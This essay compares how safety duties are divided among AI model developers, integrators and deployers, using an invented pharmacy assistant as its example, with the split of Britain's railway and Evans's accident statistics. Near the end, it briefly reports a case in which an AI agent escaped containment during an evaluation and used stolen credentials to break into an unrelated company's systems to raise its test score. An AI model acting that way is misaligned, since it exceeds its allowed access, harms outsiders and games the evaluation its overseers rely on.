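# Dividing safety duties between AI developers and the companies that deploy their models: lessons from split railways

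## Who does what in an AI product and on a split railway

A foundation model is a large AI model that a company trains for many uses and that other firms build products on. EU law calls it a general-purpose AI model. The company that trains it often sells access to software firms, which use the model to build a tutoring service, a claims handler or a search tool for hospital records. The software firms supply these products to organisations that offer them to the public. Several companies have therefore shaped what the product does, and if it gives someone dangerous advice, the fault may lie with any one of them or in how their work fits together. Dividing the safety work means deciding in advance which firm tests what, which firm monitors the product for problems, and who can stop it.

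Britain faced the same problem in the 1990s, when it split its state railway into separate track, train and maintenance firms that shared the job of keeping trains safe. Engineers, auditors and statisticians have studied the results. Their work does not cover foundation models, so any lessons for AI have to be inferred, and in some respects the two industries differ too much for those lessons to apply.

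### The three roles in a medicines assistant

In an invented example, a pharmacy chain adds a medicines-advice assistant to its app. A customer can ask whether she may take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets, or what to do about a missed dose of an antibiotic. The chain bought the assistant from a software firm, which built it on another company's model. Each time a customer types a question, the software firm's program sends text over the internet to the model company's computers, through an application programming interface (API), and receives the model's answer.

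The company that trained the model is the developer. The software firm is the integrator, because it builds a product on someone else's model. The pharmacy chain is the deployer, the organisation that uses the finished product under its own authority. Authors use these names differently. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses "deployer" for the integrator and "user" for the deployer, and the EU's AI Act uses its own terms. Anyone comparing contracts or papers should therefore check which firm each word refers to.

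The developer holds the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model responds. It chose the training data, trained the model to refuse some requests, and may filter the text of the model's inputs and outputs. It also decides when a new version replaces an old one.

The integrator writes the system instructions, a standing text that the model receives before every customer's question. For the pharmacy, the software firm might write that the assistant must discuss only medicines, never change a prescribed dose, and transfer anyone who mentions chest pain to a human pharmacist. The integrator also connects the model to tools, such as a database of drug interactions or the customer's dispensing record.

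The pharmacy chain makes the remaining decisions, which look less technical but matter a good deal. It chooses who may use the assistant, what the app promises them, whether a pharmacist reviews the answers, and when to switch the assistant off.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) puts the boundary in the same place. A firm that uses a model through an API controls the prompt, the context and the surrounding guardrails, but not the weights, the training data, the model updates or the supplier's logging. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) also treats system prompts and retrieval (looking up documents to add to a prompt) as separate from the model, because the model's creator intends other people to change them.

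The same paper points out that an outsider may be unable to tell whether a supplier's "model" is one trained network or a collection of trained and hand-written parts. This matters to the software firm because it may be relying on a filter outside the weights, which the developer could change without announcing a new model.

A typical division for the pharmacy assistant would look like this, though contracts can move some of the entries.

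| | Developer | Integrator (software firm) | Deployer (pharmacy chain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Trains, stores and replaces them | No access | No access |
| Built-in safeguards | Designs them and knows their test results | Can test them from outside | Notices them mainly when the assistant refuses |
| System instructions | Receives the text but does not write it | Writes and edits them | Sees them only if the integrator agrees |
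| Connected tools | Sees what the tools return to the model | Chooses and connects them | Owns some of the data, such as dispensing records |
| Users | Does not know who they are | Sees their questions | Knows them and can contact them |
| Logs | Requests and answers, for as long as its terms allow | The full record of the product, including tool use | Complaints, pharmacists' notes and whatever the integrator shares |

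### What each firm can see

No column of that table covers the whole product. Reed and colleagues describe the same pattern in AI supply chains generally. Developers understand their models' limits and known failure modes, but don't know how other firms will use the models. Integrators are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they adapt the model for the settings where harm happens. Deployers understand their own use best, but may not know about a weakness that someone further up the chain has found.

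Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a risk can stay hidden from the firm that is supposed to manage it. A supplier may know about the risk but not disclose it, most likely for commercial confidentiality. It may not know that it has created a risk. Or the risk may come from the interaction of several firms' technologies and appear only when the product is in use.

The last possibility is the hardest to guard against. In the pharmacy example, suppose the developer's tests show that the model sometimes confuses drugs with similar names late in a long conversation. The software firm, unaware of this, has connected an interaction database that looks up medicines by British brand name. The chain knows that customers at certain branches often use the names of medicines they bought abroad. Each fact looks minor to the firm that holds it, but together they mean the assistant may look up the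 wrong drug and report no interaction. This is an interface hazard, a danger that arises from how two firms' work combines and that neither may see by examining its own part.

Firms further down the chain therefore rely on what the firms above them disclose. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that companies building on a foundation model depend on the developer's assurances about how it behaves. It also cites evidence that software suppliers have in some settings pushed risk management onto their users, which can undermine it when those responsible for a risk lack practical control over it. The pharmacy chain would be in that position if its contract made it responsible for every wrong answer but only the software firm could edit the instructions.

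One company can fill two or three of the roles. A developer that sells its own chat app is also an integrator, and if its customer-service staff use the app at work, it is a deployer too. A pharmacy chain with enough engineers could build the assistant itself. One product can also have several integrators, working one after another or side by side.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download from the developer, shift the boundary much further. A firm that downloads the weights can run and alter the model on its own computers, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that the developer's internal controls do not reach the firms that fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples), host it or redeploy it. If our software firm had used an open-weight model, it could have strengthened or removed the model's refusals, and the developer could not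 have seen or reversed the change. A list of duties written for the API version of the assistant would then assign the developer several duties it could not carry out.

### How Britain divided its railway

Until 1994 British Rail, a state-owned body, ran the track, the signals and the trains. The government wanted competition. As Pollitt and Smith (2001), in *The Restructuring and Privatisation of British Rail*, explain, track is a natural monopoly while rival firms can compete to run trains, so ministers separated the two and then divided the pieces further. Andrew Evans, a specialist in transport risk at Imperial College London, counts about 100 separate organisations in *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain* (2007). The main ones were these:

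- Railtrack, the infrastructure manager, owned the track, bridges, stations and signals. The government set it up in 1994 and sold it in 1996.
- Twenty-five passenger train operators won franchises to run services over Railtrack's network. Separate companies ran freight.
- Three leasing companies owned the locomotives and carriages and rented them to the passenger operators.
- Seven maintenance companies and six track renewal companies worked on the infrastructure for Railtrack.
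- The Health and Safety Executive regulated safety. The Rail Regulator oversaw access to the track and what Railtrack charged for it, and a franchising office awarded the franchises and paid the subsidies.

Railtrack was a commercial company that had to oversee the safety of its own customers, the train operators, as well as the contractors working on its network. According to the National Audit Office's *Ensuring that Railtrack maintain and renew the railway network* (2000), train operators paid Railtrack £2.3 billion in access charges in 1998-99, about 90 per cent of its income. In the early years, Railtrack approved each operator's safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

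Roger Kemp compares this arrangement with British Rail in *Revisiting the causes of the Hatfield Rail Crash*. British Rail was divided internally between engineers and operators, but its chairman was accountable for the safety of the whole railway and every department could call on the same technical centre. Kemp argues that after the split, no single person or organisation had that responsibility. He is not neutral, since he was engineering director of the company that built the locomotive in the Hatfield derailment of 2000. The official inquiry blamed the maintenance contractor and Railtrack's supervision of it.

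His account also seems to conflict with the auditors' statement that Railtrack was responsible for overseeing everyone else. I think both can be true, because Railtrack had that duty but lacked the means to perform it. According to Kemp, Railtrack had let much of British Rail's engineering knowledge go to its contractors. The National Audit Office found that Railtrack and its contractors kept local records of the network's condition, but that Railtrack had no effective way to assemble a national picture for many types of asset.

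Kemp gives an example of a job that each firm could leave to the other. Railways apply grease where the wheel's flange, the rim that keeps it on the track, rubs against the rail on a curve. Equipment on the train or beside the line can apply it. With too little grease, the flange wears and in an extreme case climbs the rail. If there is too much, it spreads to the top of the rail and trains take longer to stop. After privatisation, the industry had to ask whether the job belonged to the train operator or the track owner. After the Hatfield accident, it emerged that a large proportion of the lubricators were not working.

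### The dangers people expected

In *Safety and Regulatory Reform of Railways* (2010), written for the OECD's International Transport Forum, Evans set out the safety risks such reforms might bring. Activities once held within one organisation might be split between firms with ill-defined or uncoordinated duties. The flow of safety-critical information might weaken across company boundaries. New companies with little experience of running a railway might be less safe than established ones. Working practices were likely to change, and private operators might spend less on safety to raise profits.

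These were reasons to worry before restructuring, and Evans found no statistical evidence that it had made railways less safe. The list is still useful for deciding where to look for problems. In the pharmacy, an ill-defined duty might be withdrawing an answer when a regulator issues a new warning about a drug. Information could be lost if the software firm reduces forty pages of the developer's test results to one reassuring line in its brochure. The software firm could be the inexperienced entrant if it has never built a medical product. As for spending, paying pharmacists to read transcripts is an obvious cost to cut.

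Evans also warned that established operators might protect their own markets by claiming that newcomers were unsafe, or by withholding the experience and information newcomers needed to be safe. A developer that sells its own health assistant would have a similar motive to withhold test results from a competing software firm.

### How far the comparison goes

AI products and split railways are alike in the ways that matter most for dividing safety duties. In both, many firms depend on a component that someone else controls, each firm sees only part of the system, and some of the dangers arise where the parts meet. The split itself is not necessarily the problem in either industry. Kemp observes that airlines, airports and air traffic control achieve high levels of safety under many separate owners, and concludes that safety depends on how the parties manage the separation.

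The developer roughly corresponds to Railtrack, and the deployer is closest to a train operator, since both serve the public. The match is inexact because train operators dealt directly with Railtrack and had contracts with it. The pharmacy chain may have no contract with the developer, and it learns about the model only through the software firm.

Scale is a larger difference. Railtrack could read a safety case from each of its 25 passenger operators, but one model can serve thousands of deployers. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that a model's developer will find many of its eventual uses hard or impossible to foresee. It seems unrealistic to expect a developer to vet each customer's product as Railtrack vetted train operators. Wang and colleagues do not think the difficulty of foreseeing uses excuses developers,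 who still control the core components and what they release.

AI products can also change faster than trains. Kemp describes trains on the line through Hatfield becoming heavier, stiffer and more powerful over about thirty years, in steps so small that none prompted a new safety analysis. A developer can replace a hosted model overnight, for every customer at once. AI agents, which choose their own means of reaching a goal and act on other systems, can change even without a new version. Reed and colleagues cite work on "runtime behavioural drift", in which an agent's behaviour shifts through accumulated interaction.

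Models are also less predictable than track. Rail failures are hard to calculate, but an inspector can look for cracks, and after the Hatfield crash, investigators reassembled pieces of the broken rail and found fatigue cracks in it. Wang and colleagues report that the same model can behave markedly differently on seemingly similar tasks, depending on how firms have adapted it. They also argue that once another firm has fine-tuned a model or built it into a larger application, nobody can cleanly separate the original parts to see who was responsible for what. This argument is most convincing for fine-tuned models. In the pharmacy assistant, the system instructions remain separate text, so an investigator could run the same question with and without them, provided the developer had kept the version of the model that gave the bad answer.

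Finally, a train operator that disliked Railtrack's track had no other track to use, whereas the software firm can often switch to another developer. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) describes how published configurations and adaptation tools can let a firm reuse parts of its data-processing and evaluation work when it switches. But what a firm learns from running one family of models helps it most with that same family, which gives it a reason to stay. Wang and colleagues also count only a small number of developers and say they have immense market power. So the threat of leaving may get the software firm better information about the model, but probably not on every point it would like. Switching also creates a safety problem, because the firm's old test results describe a model that the pharmacy's customers are no longer using.

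## What splitting did to railway accident rates

The best evidence on whether splitting a railway makes it more dangerous comes from Britain, mostly from the work of Andrew Evans. Raw accident counts cannot settle the question, because Britain's railways had been getting safer for decades before 1994 and would probably have kept improving under any owner. Evans therefore compared the frequency of accidents after the break-up with the frequency expected if British Rail's improvement had continued.

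### How Evans built the comparison

For *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain*, Evans took official accident records from 1967 onwards and fitted a curve to the British Rail years for each class of accident. The model treats accidents as random events whose average rate falls by a constant percentage each year. As Evans (2013), in *The economics of railway safety*, writes it, the mean number of accidents in year *t* is

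λₜ = a · kₜ · exp(bt)

Here kₜ is the distance trains ran in that year, a sets the general level, and b is the annual rate of change. Distance matters because a busier railway has more chances for accidents, and trains ran further after privatisation. For fatal train collisions, derailments and overruns (trains hitting the buffers at the end of a line), the estimate of b was about minus 5 per cent a year. A 5 per cent annual fall cuts the accident rate by 64 per cent over twenty years.

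Evans then extended each curve past 1994 and multiplied it by the distance trains actually ran. This gave the number of accidents to expect if British Rail's trend had continued, and he compared it with the actual number up to 2003. The OECD review gives the results for four classes of accident.

| Class of accident | British Rail's trend | Expected after 1994 | Actual | Difference (standard error) |
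|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents to individuals, such as people struck by trains (excluding trespassers) | −3.6% a year | 319 | 209 | −110 (26) |
| Fatal train collisions, derailments and overruns | −5.0% a year | 10.8 | 9 | −1.8 (5.0) |
| Fatal collisions between trains and road vehicles | −1.5% a year | 43.5 | 28 | −15.5 (11.4) |
| All significant train accidents, mostly non-fatal | −4.3% a year | 1,146 | 915 | −231 (55) |

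Accidents were below the trend in every class, and only deaths were higher than expected. Fatal train accidents killed 59 people after 1994, compared with 39.6 expected, because a single collision at Ladbroke Grove in 1999 killed 31. Death tolls vary so much between crashes that the difference of 19.4 has a standard error of 28.9, so chance could easily explain it.

In the published results, deaths in train crashes were above the trend, although BBC News' *Rail 'safer' after privatisation* (2007) reported Evans as saying that about 150 people who might have been expected to die "in crashes" had probably lived. Nearly all the reduction below the expected number of deaths came from accidents to individuals, in which 212 people died against 330 expected. Those accidents depend less than derailments do on how well track and train firms work together, so they are weaker evidence about the split.

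### How much nine accidents can tell

The standard error measures how far a result might differ from the true value by chance. For fatal train accidents, the count of nine, treated as random events, has a standard error of 3.0, the square root of nine. The expected number is also uncertain, with a standard error of 4.0, because Evans estimated British Rail's trend from only 71 fatal accidents. A slightly shallower trend would have raised the expected number. Squaring the two standard errors, adding them and taking the square root gives a combined standard error of 5.0.

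The 95 per cent range, about two standard errors either side of the result, runs from 11.6 fewer accidents than expected to 8.0 more. Since 10.8 accidents were expected, the data do not rule out a fatal accident rate about 74 per cent above British Rail's trend. The calculation is crude with numbers this small, because its lower limit implies fewer than zero accidents. Using the ratio of actual to expected accidents avoids that problem and gives a range from about a third of the trend to a little over twice it.

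Evans calls his results strong evidence against the view that privatisation made safety worse, though he does not claim that it improved safety. His conclusion seems too strong for fatal train accidents alone. The data on those accidents show no sign of harm, but even a large harm could have gone undetected.

The count of all significant train accidents is much more informative because it is much larger. By the same arithmetic, it was between 123 and 339 accidents below the trend, or roughly 11 to 30 per cent. That is very hard to reconcile with a general loss of control over trains and track. But this count covers every railway in Britain, including metros, which the 1994 reform did not split. A railway could also, in principle, have fewer minor derailments while its risk of a rare disaster grew.

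Judging the pharmacy assistant would involve the same difficulty. Suppose the chain changes how it shares checking work with the software firm, and serious medication errors fall from eleven a year to nine. That drop would be almost no evidence that the change helped. Pharmacists might correct thousands of the assistant's answers, though, and a change in that number would show up quickly, provided they kept recording corrections in the same way.

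Finding a baseline is a harder problem. Evans could compare accidents with the distance trains ran, using 27 years of records from a single operator. An AI product built on another company's model has usually been divided among firms from the start, so there may be no undivided period to compare it with. Railway statistics cannot replace that comparison, and at most they make it less plausible that division among firms is always disastrous.

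### Selling a railway and splitting it

Britain sold its railway and split it at nearly the same time. Evans's comparison therefore measures all the changes together, including new owners, new contracts, new safety rules and the separation of track from trains. Other countries made only some of these changes, and their experience might help to distinguish the effects.

Japan privatised its national railway in 1987. Evans's analysis of that reform found 331 train accidents in the following twenty years against 452 expected, a difference of 121 with a standard error of 70. This suggests that private ownership did no harm there. But the result does not test a split between track and trains, because Japan divided its passenger railway mainly by region and each new company kept both its tracks and its trains.

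American railways were already private. The main reform, in 1980, let them set prices and choose their traffic, and they kept running trains over their own track. According to the OECD review, Clarke and Loeb (2005) found that deaths did not rise after deregulation and suspected that better profits had helped to reduce them. There is some support for this in the 1960s, when railroads short of money let their track decay while introducing heavier freight cars, and derailments from broken rails rose sharply. This is a useful warning about underinvesting in a shared component, but those railroads had not been split.

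Two wider reviews include little evidence on railways. In a 2006 review of transport deregulation, Elvik found 25 usable studies, only two of them on railways, and concluded that deregulation did not appear to have harmed safety. Egan and colleagues searched in 2007 for research on privatisation and health in any industry across the OECD countries since 1945. They narrowed more than 13,000 titles to 11 studies, one of them on rail. They found no robust evidence of more injuries, though in the strongest study stress-related illness rose among staff after a privatisation that cut jobs. The British rail study in both reviews was an early version of Evans's paper, so neither review independently confirms it.

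Sweden comes closest to a clean test because it split its railway without selling it. In 1988 it gave the track to a government agency and left the trains with the state operator. *Restructuring Sweden's railways* (Nilsson, 2002) cites earlier work by Bäckman showing that accident risks kept falling afterwards. That is encouraging, but it is a brief remark in a paper about economics. Nilsson's other figures suggest different reasons for the improvement. Investment in the network rose more than fivefold in real terms by its peak in 1995, and three-quarters of lines had automatic train control, which improves safety whoever owns the track.

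In Sweden, the think tank Katalys (2025) disputes the favourable account, linking accidents and safety problems to lack of control, pressure on employees and fragmented responsibilities. *The Impact of Railway Liberalisation on Social and Working Conditions* (Voss and Benning, 2023), a report for the European Transport Workers' Federation, makes a similar case for Europe as a whole. The federation has an interest in the report's conclusions because it represents people who lost jobs and bargaining power through these reforms. Those workers are also the most likely to notice when nobody is doing a particular task.

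Fatal train accidents have become much rarer across Europe over the period when EU law pushed countries to separate track from trains. ETSC's *European rail accident rate declined by 80% since 1990* (2021) reports Evans's estimate that the rate fell by around 6 per cent a year between 1990 and 2019. Evans (2022), in *Rail Safety*, estimates a fall of 5.4 per cent a year from 1990 to 2017, with the 2017 rate 77 per cent below the 1990 rate. The accident series in the European Union Agency for Railways (2024) report runs to 2022.

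The fall in Europe's average accident rate cannot show what splitting the railways did, because countries split them at different times and to different degrees. *Vertical Separation in Railways* (Macário, Montero and dell'Olio, 2025) describes how Germany kept track and trains in one group but separated their functions, while Britain separated track from trains completely. A proper test would compare accident trends in countries with different structures. PACTS, a British transport safety council, notes that accident rates and trends differ significantly between countries, but that the estimates for many countries are very imprecise. Even a well-designed comparison might therefore miss a moderate effect.

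Lawmakers required a report by January 2006 on the reforms' effect on safety in each member state, according to the European Commission's *Implementation of first railway package*. But the common European accident data available to Evans when he wrote the OECD review went back only to 2004, too late to show the trend before the first reforms.

Researchers have studied costs more closely. *EVES-Rail* (van de Velde, Nash and colleagues, 2012), commissioned by the European railway companies' association, found that separation made little difference to costs at average traffic levels but raised them on busy networks. Its explanation was that one firm may have to pay for a measure while another gets most of the benefit. The study measured costs and rail's share of traffic, so applying this explanation to safety is an inference, but the greasing of rails fits it well. A track owner may see little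 reason to pay for lubricators that mainly reduce wear on the train operator's wheels. In the pharmacy case, the developer would pay to test its model on thousands of similar drug names, while the chain and its customers would get most of the benefit.

### Crashes that the break-up may have caused

In a 2001 book, the journalist Christian Wolmar examined the decisions that led to the crashes at Ladbroke Grove and Hatfield and argued that neither crash would have happened under British Rail.

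Evans accepts that such arguments are plausible, though unprovable. He objects that they leave out the other accidents that might have happened if British Rail had continued. Histories of particular crashes can't cover accidents that never happened, so they lean towards concluding that change made things worse. A statistical trend is one way to estimate how many accidents there would have been under British Rail.

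Evans's figures are good evidence against the claim that the railway as a whole became more dangerous, but they do not show that Wolmar was wrong about the crashes he examined. The break-up could have caused some accidents by muddling responsibilities while new equipment or better supervision prevented more, so that the total still fell. The figures are consistent with both that possibility and a break-up that did no harm.

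Evans's totals would help a minister decide whether to allow separate firms. When the firms are already separate, as they are for almost everyone dividing duties for an AI product, whoever drafts the contract needs to know how particular tasks came to be neglected. Accident histories show this better than the totals do, but they don't measure how often tasks are neglected.

### Other reasons for the good record

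One rival explanation is that the government watched the divided railway more closely. The Railway Inspectorate, the public body that regulated railway safety, had 30 to 40 staff for most of the 1980s, 71 by March 1994 and about 200 by 2006. The OECD review attributes most of this growth to restructuring, which created many more organisations to supervise, more turnover among them and far more documents to check. A separate accident investigation branch, which began work in 2005, had another 45 people.

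The number of inspectors rose only from 71 to 108 in the first six years after the break-up, then jumped to 186 by March 2002. The extra inspectors can hardly explain why fatal train accidents stayed close to British Rail's trend between 1994 and 1998, before most of them arrived, but they might have contributed to the better results that followed. Evans suggests that the government may have been too slow to recruit, and says the data cannot show whether any particular change in regulation helped.

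The evidence that accidents did not rise after Britain split its railways comes from a period when the number of inspectors nearly trebled. Nobody has observed the British split without stronger supervision, so this evidence gives a government little reason to think that AI supply chains can multiply safely while its regulator stays the same size.

Technology is another possible explanation. Britain introduced the Train Protection and Warning System, which brakes a train automatically if it passes certain red signals or approaches them too fast. Until the end of the 1990s, drivers passing signals at danger caused about four fatal accidents a decade. When Evans wrote his OECD review, there had been none since Ladbroke Grove. The pattern on the Continent looks similar. ETSC reports that the share of accidents with this cause fell from 40 per cent in the 1990s to 21 per cent in the 2010s, which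 Evans credits to train protection. But according to the PACTS summary of an earlier working paper by Evans, the mix of causes had not changed, so the European evidence is less settled than the British.

Train protection does not explain all of the fall in accidents, however. *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways* (Evans, 2020) separates the accidents that automatic protection could not have prevented, and these also fell.

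| Period | Fatal collisions, derailments and overruns | Of these, not preventable by automatic train protection | All, per billion train-kilometres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–1991 | 10 | 6 | 4.7 |
| 1992–1996 | 6 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 1997–2001 | 3 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 2002–2006 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 2007–2011 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 2012–2016 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2017–2019 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

How crashes are classified affects these small numbers. Ten people died at Great Heck in 2001 when a car ran off a motorway onto the line and two trains then collided. Evans counts that crash among collisions with road vehicles, so it does not appear in the table.

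If British Rail's 5 per cent trend had continued, there would have been roughly eleven fatal train accidents between 2004 and 2019, given the distances trains ran. There was only one, which makes it hard to argue that the break-up did lasting damage to train safety, although the estimate is rough and a trend becomes less reliable the further one extends it. By then, the railway also had train protection, many more inspectors and a different arrangement for maintaining its track, so the result doesn't show that the original split made trains safer.

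Britain has had at least two fatal train accidents since 2019. In August 2020, a train derailed after heavy rain at Carmont in Scotland (Office of Rail and Road, *Annual Report of Health and Safety on Britain's Railways*). In October 2024, two trains collided at Talerddig in Wales (Rail Accident Investigation Branch, *Annual Report for 2025*). Evans had estimated an average of 0.17 fatal train accidents a year in 2019. At that rate, the chance of two or more in five years is about one in five, so these accidents do not by themselves show that the improvement has ended.

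### Putting the pieces back together

Britain has already reversed part of its split. Network Rail, which replaced Railtrack as owner of the track in 2002, announced in 2003 that it would take track maintenance back in-house from its contractors, and completed the transfer the following year. Contractors continued to do much of the renewal work, and separate companies continued to run the trains.

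The one fatal accident in the table for 2007–2011 happened under this arrangement. On 23 February 2007 an express train derailed at Grayrigg in Cumbria, and one passenger died. The train had run over a set of points, the movable rails that direct a train from one track to another, where the bars holding the moving rails the right distance apart had failed. Network Rail's own staff should have inspected the points five days earlier and could have found the damage then, but they did not carry out the inspection.

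The people who planned that inspection and the person meant to carry it out worked for the same company. Bringing work in-house had removed the risk that a contractor and its client would each leave a job to the other, but it had not ensured that someone would notice a missed job. In the pharmacy example, the chain could hire the software firm's engineers and still have nobody test the assistant after an update. It would need a record of which tests were due and a person to check that they had happened, whoever employed the testers.

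Evans's objection to Wolmar applies here too. Grayrigg does not show that in-house maintenance was worse than contracting, just as Hatfield does not show that it was better. The fact that there was only one fatal accident between 2004 and 2019 cannot prove that in-house maintenance was better either, since train protection and closer regulation arrived at about the same time.

The government has since moved to reunite track and trains. A 2024 Act provided for passenger services to move into public ownership as the private operators' contracts ended. In November 2025 ministers introduced a Railways Bill to create Great British Railways, a public body that would take over Network Rail's infrastructure and run most passenger trains in England. They expected the body to begin work about a year after the bill became law. Before citing Great British Railways as a working model, readers would need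 to confirm that the legislation is in force and the body is operating.

Ministers' main arguments for the change were unreliable services, complicated fares, waste and the lack of anyone accountable for the whole railway. A rise in accidents was not one of them, and Evans's figures would have given that argument little support. Their plan leaves some boundaries in place. Freight companies and some independent passenger operators would still run over track that Great British Railways controls, and the Office of Rail and Road would remain the safety regulator. Even on a largely reunited railway, someone would still have to settle which firm does what where trains and track meet.

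## Deciding which firm should carry each duty

The best way to divide safety work is to start with a list of tasks. If the pharmacy chain, the software firm and the model developer begin by discussing who is "responsible for safety", each can accept some of the responsibility without agreeing to do anything in particular.

Each entry on the list should be narrow enough for someone to check whether a firm has done it. "Testing" is too broad because it covers finding out whether the model mixes up similar drug names, whether the finished assistant transfers a customer with chest pain to a pharmacist, and whether the model and the assistant still work after an update. Different firms may be best placed to do each of these. It helps to find the tasks by going through the product's life in order and listing what has to happen before launch, on an ordinary day, when something changes, and when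 something goes wrong.

### Four questions about each task

The firms can then ask four questions about every task on the list.

1. Who can see the danger? The chain's pharmacists hear about wrong answers, while the developer may see the same mistake across many customers' products.
2. Who can change the part that causes it? Only the developer can alter the weights, and only the software firm can edit the instructions.
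3. Who can do so most cheaply, counting the cost to all the firms together?
4. Who has the skill, or could reasonably acquire it?

Three of these questions match principles proposed by the lawyer Fabian Teichmann. In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) proposes dividing duties by foreseeability, control, capability and benefit. Under the benefit principle, firms that profit from AI should carry a matching share of the responsibility. That is a fair guide to who should pay, but it can give a task to a firm that cannot do it. The pharmacy chain, for example, profits from the assistant but cannot retrain the model. The question about cost therefore replaces benefit here. It comes from the economics of law, where scholars call the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost the "cheapest cost avoider".

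Which firm can fix a fault more cheaply depends on how many products share it. Suppose, using invented figures, that the model confuses two drugs with similar names. The developer could correct this by further training for £200,000. For £5,000, the software firm could make the assistant ask customers to confirm the name on the packet. If the pharmacy assistant is the only product affected, the software firm should act. If more than forty integrators would each have to spend £5,000, it is cheaper overall for the developer to correct the model. The software firm may still need to add its confirmation step straight away, because training takes time. A single integrator usually can't find out how many products share the fault.

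*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the University of California, Berkeley, offers a useful rule for assigning duties by skill. It advises an organisation to take on the tasks for which it has enough information or capability to act constructively, or substantially more than others in the chain. Having the opportunity to develop the capability also counts. Otherwise a firm could escape a duty by never hiring anyone who knew how to perform it. But several firms may have enough capability for the same task, and they would still have to choose which of them should do it.

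When the answers to the four questions are different firms, the entry often combines two tasks. A pharmacist can notice a wrong answer but can't correct the assistant, so the pharmacy chain should report errors and the software firm should correct them. Teichmann similarly divides responsibility for a high-risk system's accuracy. The developer trains a sound model and discloses its known limits, the integrator checks the model in the specific application, and the deployer monitors its performance in use.

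Each task then needs one accountable firm. That firm can pay someone else to do the work, but it must make sure the task gets done and answer for it if it doesn't. The record should also state what the other firms must provide, by when, and what the accountable firm will do if they don't. For instance, if the developer hasn't sent information about a new version of the model, the software firm might keep using the old one. Where a statute already assigns a task to one of the firms, they have to start from that assignment.

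### The case for putting the developer first

The developer makes the model that all the products share, so one repair by the developer protects every deployer. If a thousand products depend on a model that mixes up drug names and the developer doesn't fix it, each deployer has to patch its own product, and some will never discover that they need to.

Developers also tend to have the specialists and the computing power. Teichmann gives the example of a model that occasionally repeats personal data from its training set. The developer can find and reduce this through training or filters far more effectively than a firm that only uses the model. He cites an earlier edition of the Berkeley guide to support the wider point that only developers can meaningfully carry out many of the controls.

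The main objection is that the developer does not know what counts as harm in each setting. The maximum daily dose of a painkiller is routine information in a pharmacy, but a service for people in crisis may have good reason to withhold it. Blocking the answer everywhere makes the pharmacy's assistant less useful, while allowing it everywhere puts the crisis service's users at risk. A mistaken repair by the developer also reaches every deployer at once.

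Supporters of this view can reply that some faults, such as confusing one drug with another, are wrong in any product, so the developer can correct them without foreseeing each use. The developer can also provide stricter settings for integrators who want them. This is a good answer for faults in the model itself, but someone other than the developer must still decide which settings suit pharmacy customers.

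### The case for putting the deployer first

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, argues the opposite in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He points out that a model is a mathematical function that turns numbers into other numbers, and that nothing happens until someone connects it to a system that acts. He also argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose device, such as a computer or a pen, will never cause harm. The law usually holds the person who misuses such a tool responsible, not its maker.

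Howard thinks that trying to make the model itself safe would do harm by concentrating power in the few companies with full access, because the only way to prevent misuse would be to limit everyone else to a narrow service. He would rather regulate high-risk applications and require disclosure so that people using models have the information they need.

This view also has a practical basis, because harm depends heavily on who is asking and what happens after the assistant answers. The pharmacy chain knows that many of its customers are elderly and take several medicines, and it can put a pharmacist between the assistant and the patient. Teichmann makes the same point about hospitals, which can check a diagnostic tool against their own patients' data. The model's developer cannot do this for every deployment.

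The comparison with a pen is the weakest part of the argument. Training gives a model tendencies that every deployer inherits, whereas a pen has no tendency to write one thing rather than another. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, compares a language model to a die with an astronomical number of sides. The developer doesn't choose any particular roll but does choose how to weight the die. The chain may be unable to detect a bad weighting and certainly can't correct it.

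Disclosure is Howard's best reply, because a chain that knows about a weakness can work around it or decide not to buy the product. Disclosure helps only with weaknesses the developer has found and is willing to describe.

Howard also wrote that developing a model cannot be harmful, because models do nothing until someone uses them. That was easier to accept in 2023, before AI agents were common. Hilbert describes a more recent case in which an agent escaped containment during a security evaluation run with its safety classifiers switched off. It broke into an unrelated company's systems with stolen credentials to try to score higher on the test. No downstream firm was using the agent. Howard could answer that testing an agent is a use, and that whoever ran the test was the deployer. That would preserve his principle, but it would also mean that developers have safety duties before they have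 any customers.

### The case for sharing the duties

Hilbert, a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, argues that everyone who shaped a system owes some care for what it does. The developer chose the model's training goals and data. The firms that built and launched the product chose its instructions, audience and safeguards, and the user chose what to type. He would grade each party's responsibility by how specific its intentions were and how far it could foresee the harm.

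The argument for sharing duties is that the knowledge needed to foresee a failure can be split between firms. In the example of medicines bought abroad, each firm knew one of the relevant facts, and none could have predicted the wrong answer alone. Hilbert describes a similar case, in which a chatbot's designer removed its memory between turns. A user mentions a school shooting, then asks for a map of a particular school and the location of gun shops. Without memory, the chatbot cannot connect these messages. Hilbert holds the chatbot's designer more responsible for this than the model's developer.

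When firms share a duty, each can reasonably assume that another is handling it, and the work may not get done, as happened with the greasing of rails. Hilbert's own scheme allows this, because it assigns the deployment stage to "provider, deployer", which in the pharmacy case could mean both the software firm and the chain. He accepts that when several companies have supplied the data, the base model, the later training and the product, it is hard to prove how much each contributed to a harm.

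Percentage shares of responsibility also suit compensation better than prevention. A court can order a firm to pay 30 per cent of the damages, but an action such as switching off an assistant cannot be divided by percentage.

The reply is that firms can share responsibility for a system even if each task has only one owner, as long as there is a record of what the other firms must supply for it. This seems the best of the three positions because it makes the developer responsible for behavior that would be wrong in any deployment, and the deployer responsible for decisions that depend on its customers. It also takes the most work to maintain, because each task depends on information from another company. Tasks that nobody has thought of won't have an owner, so someone must also be responsible for looking for them.

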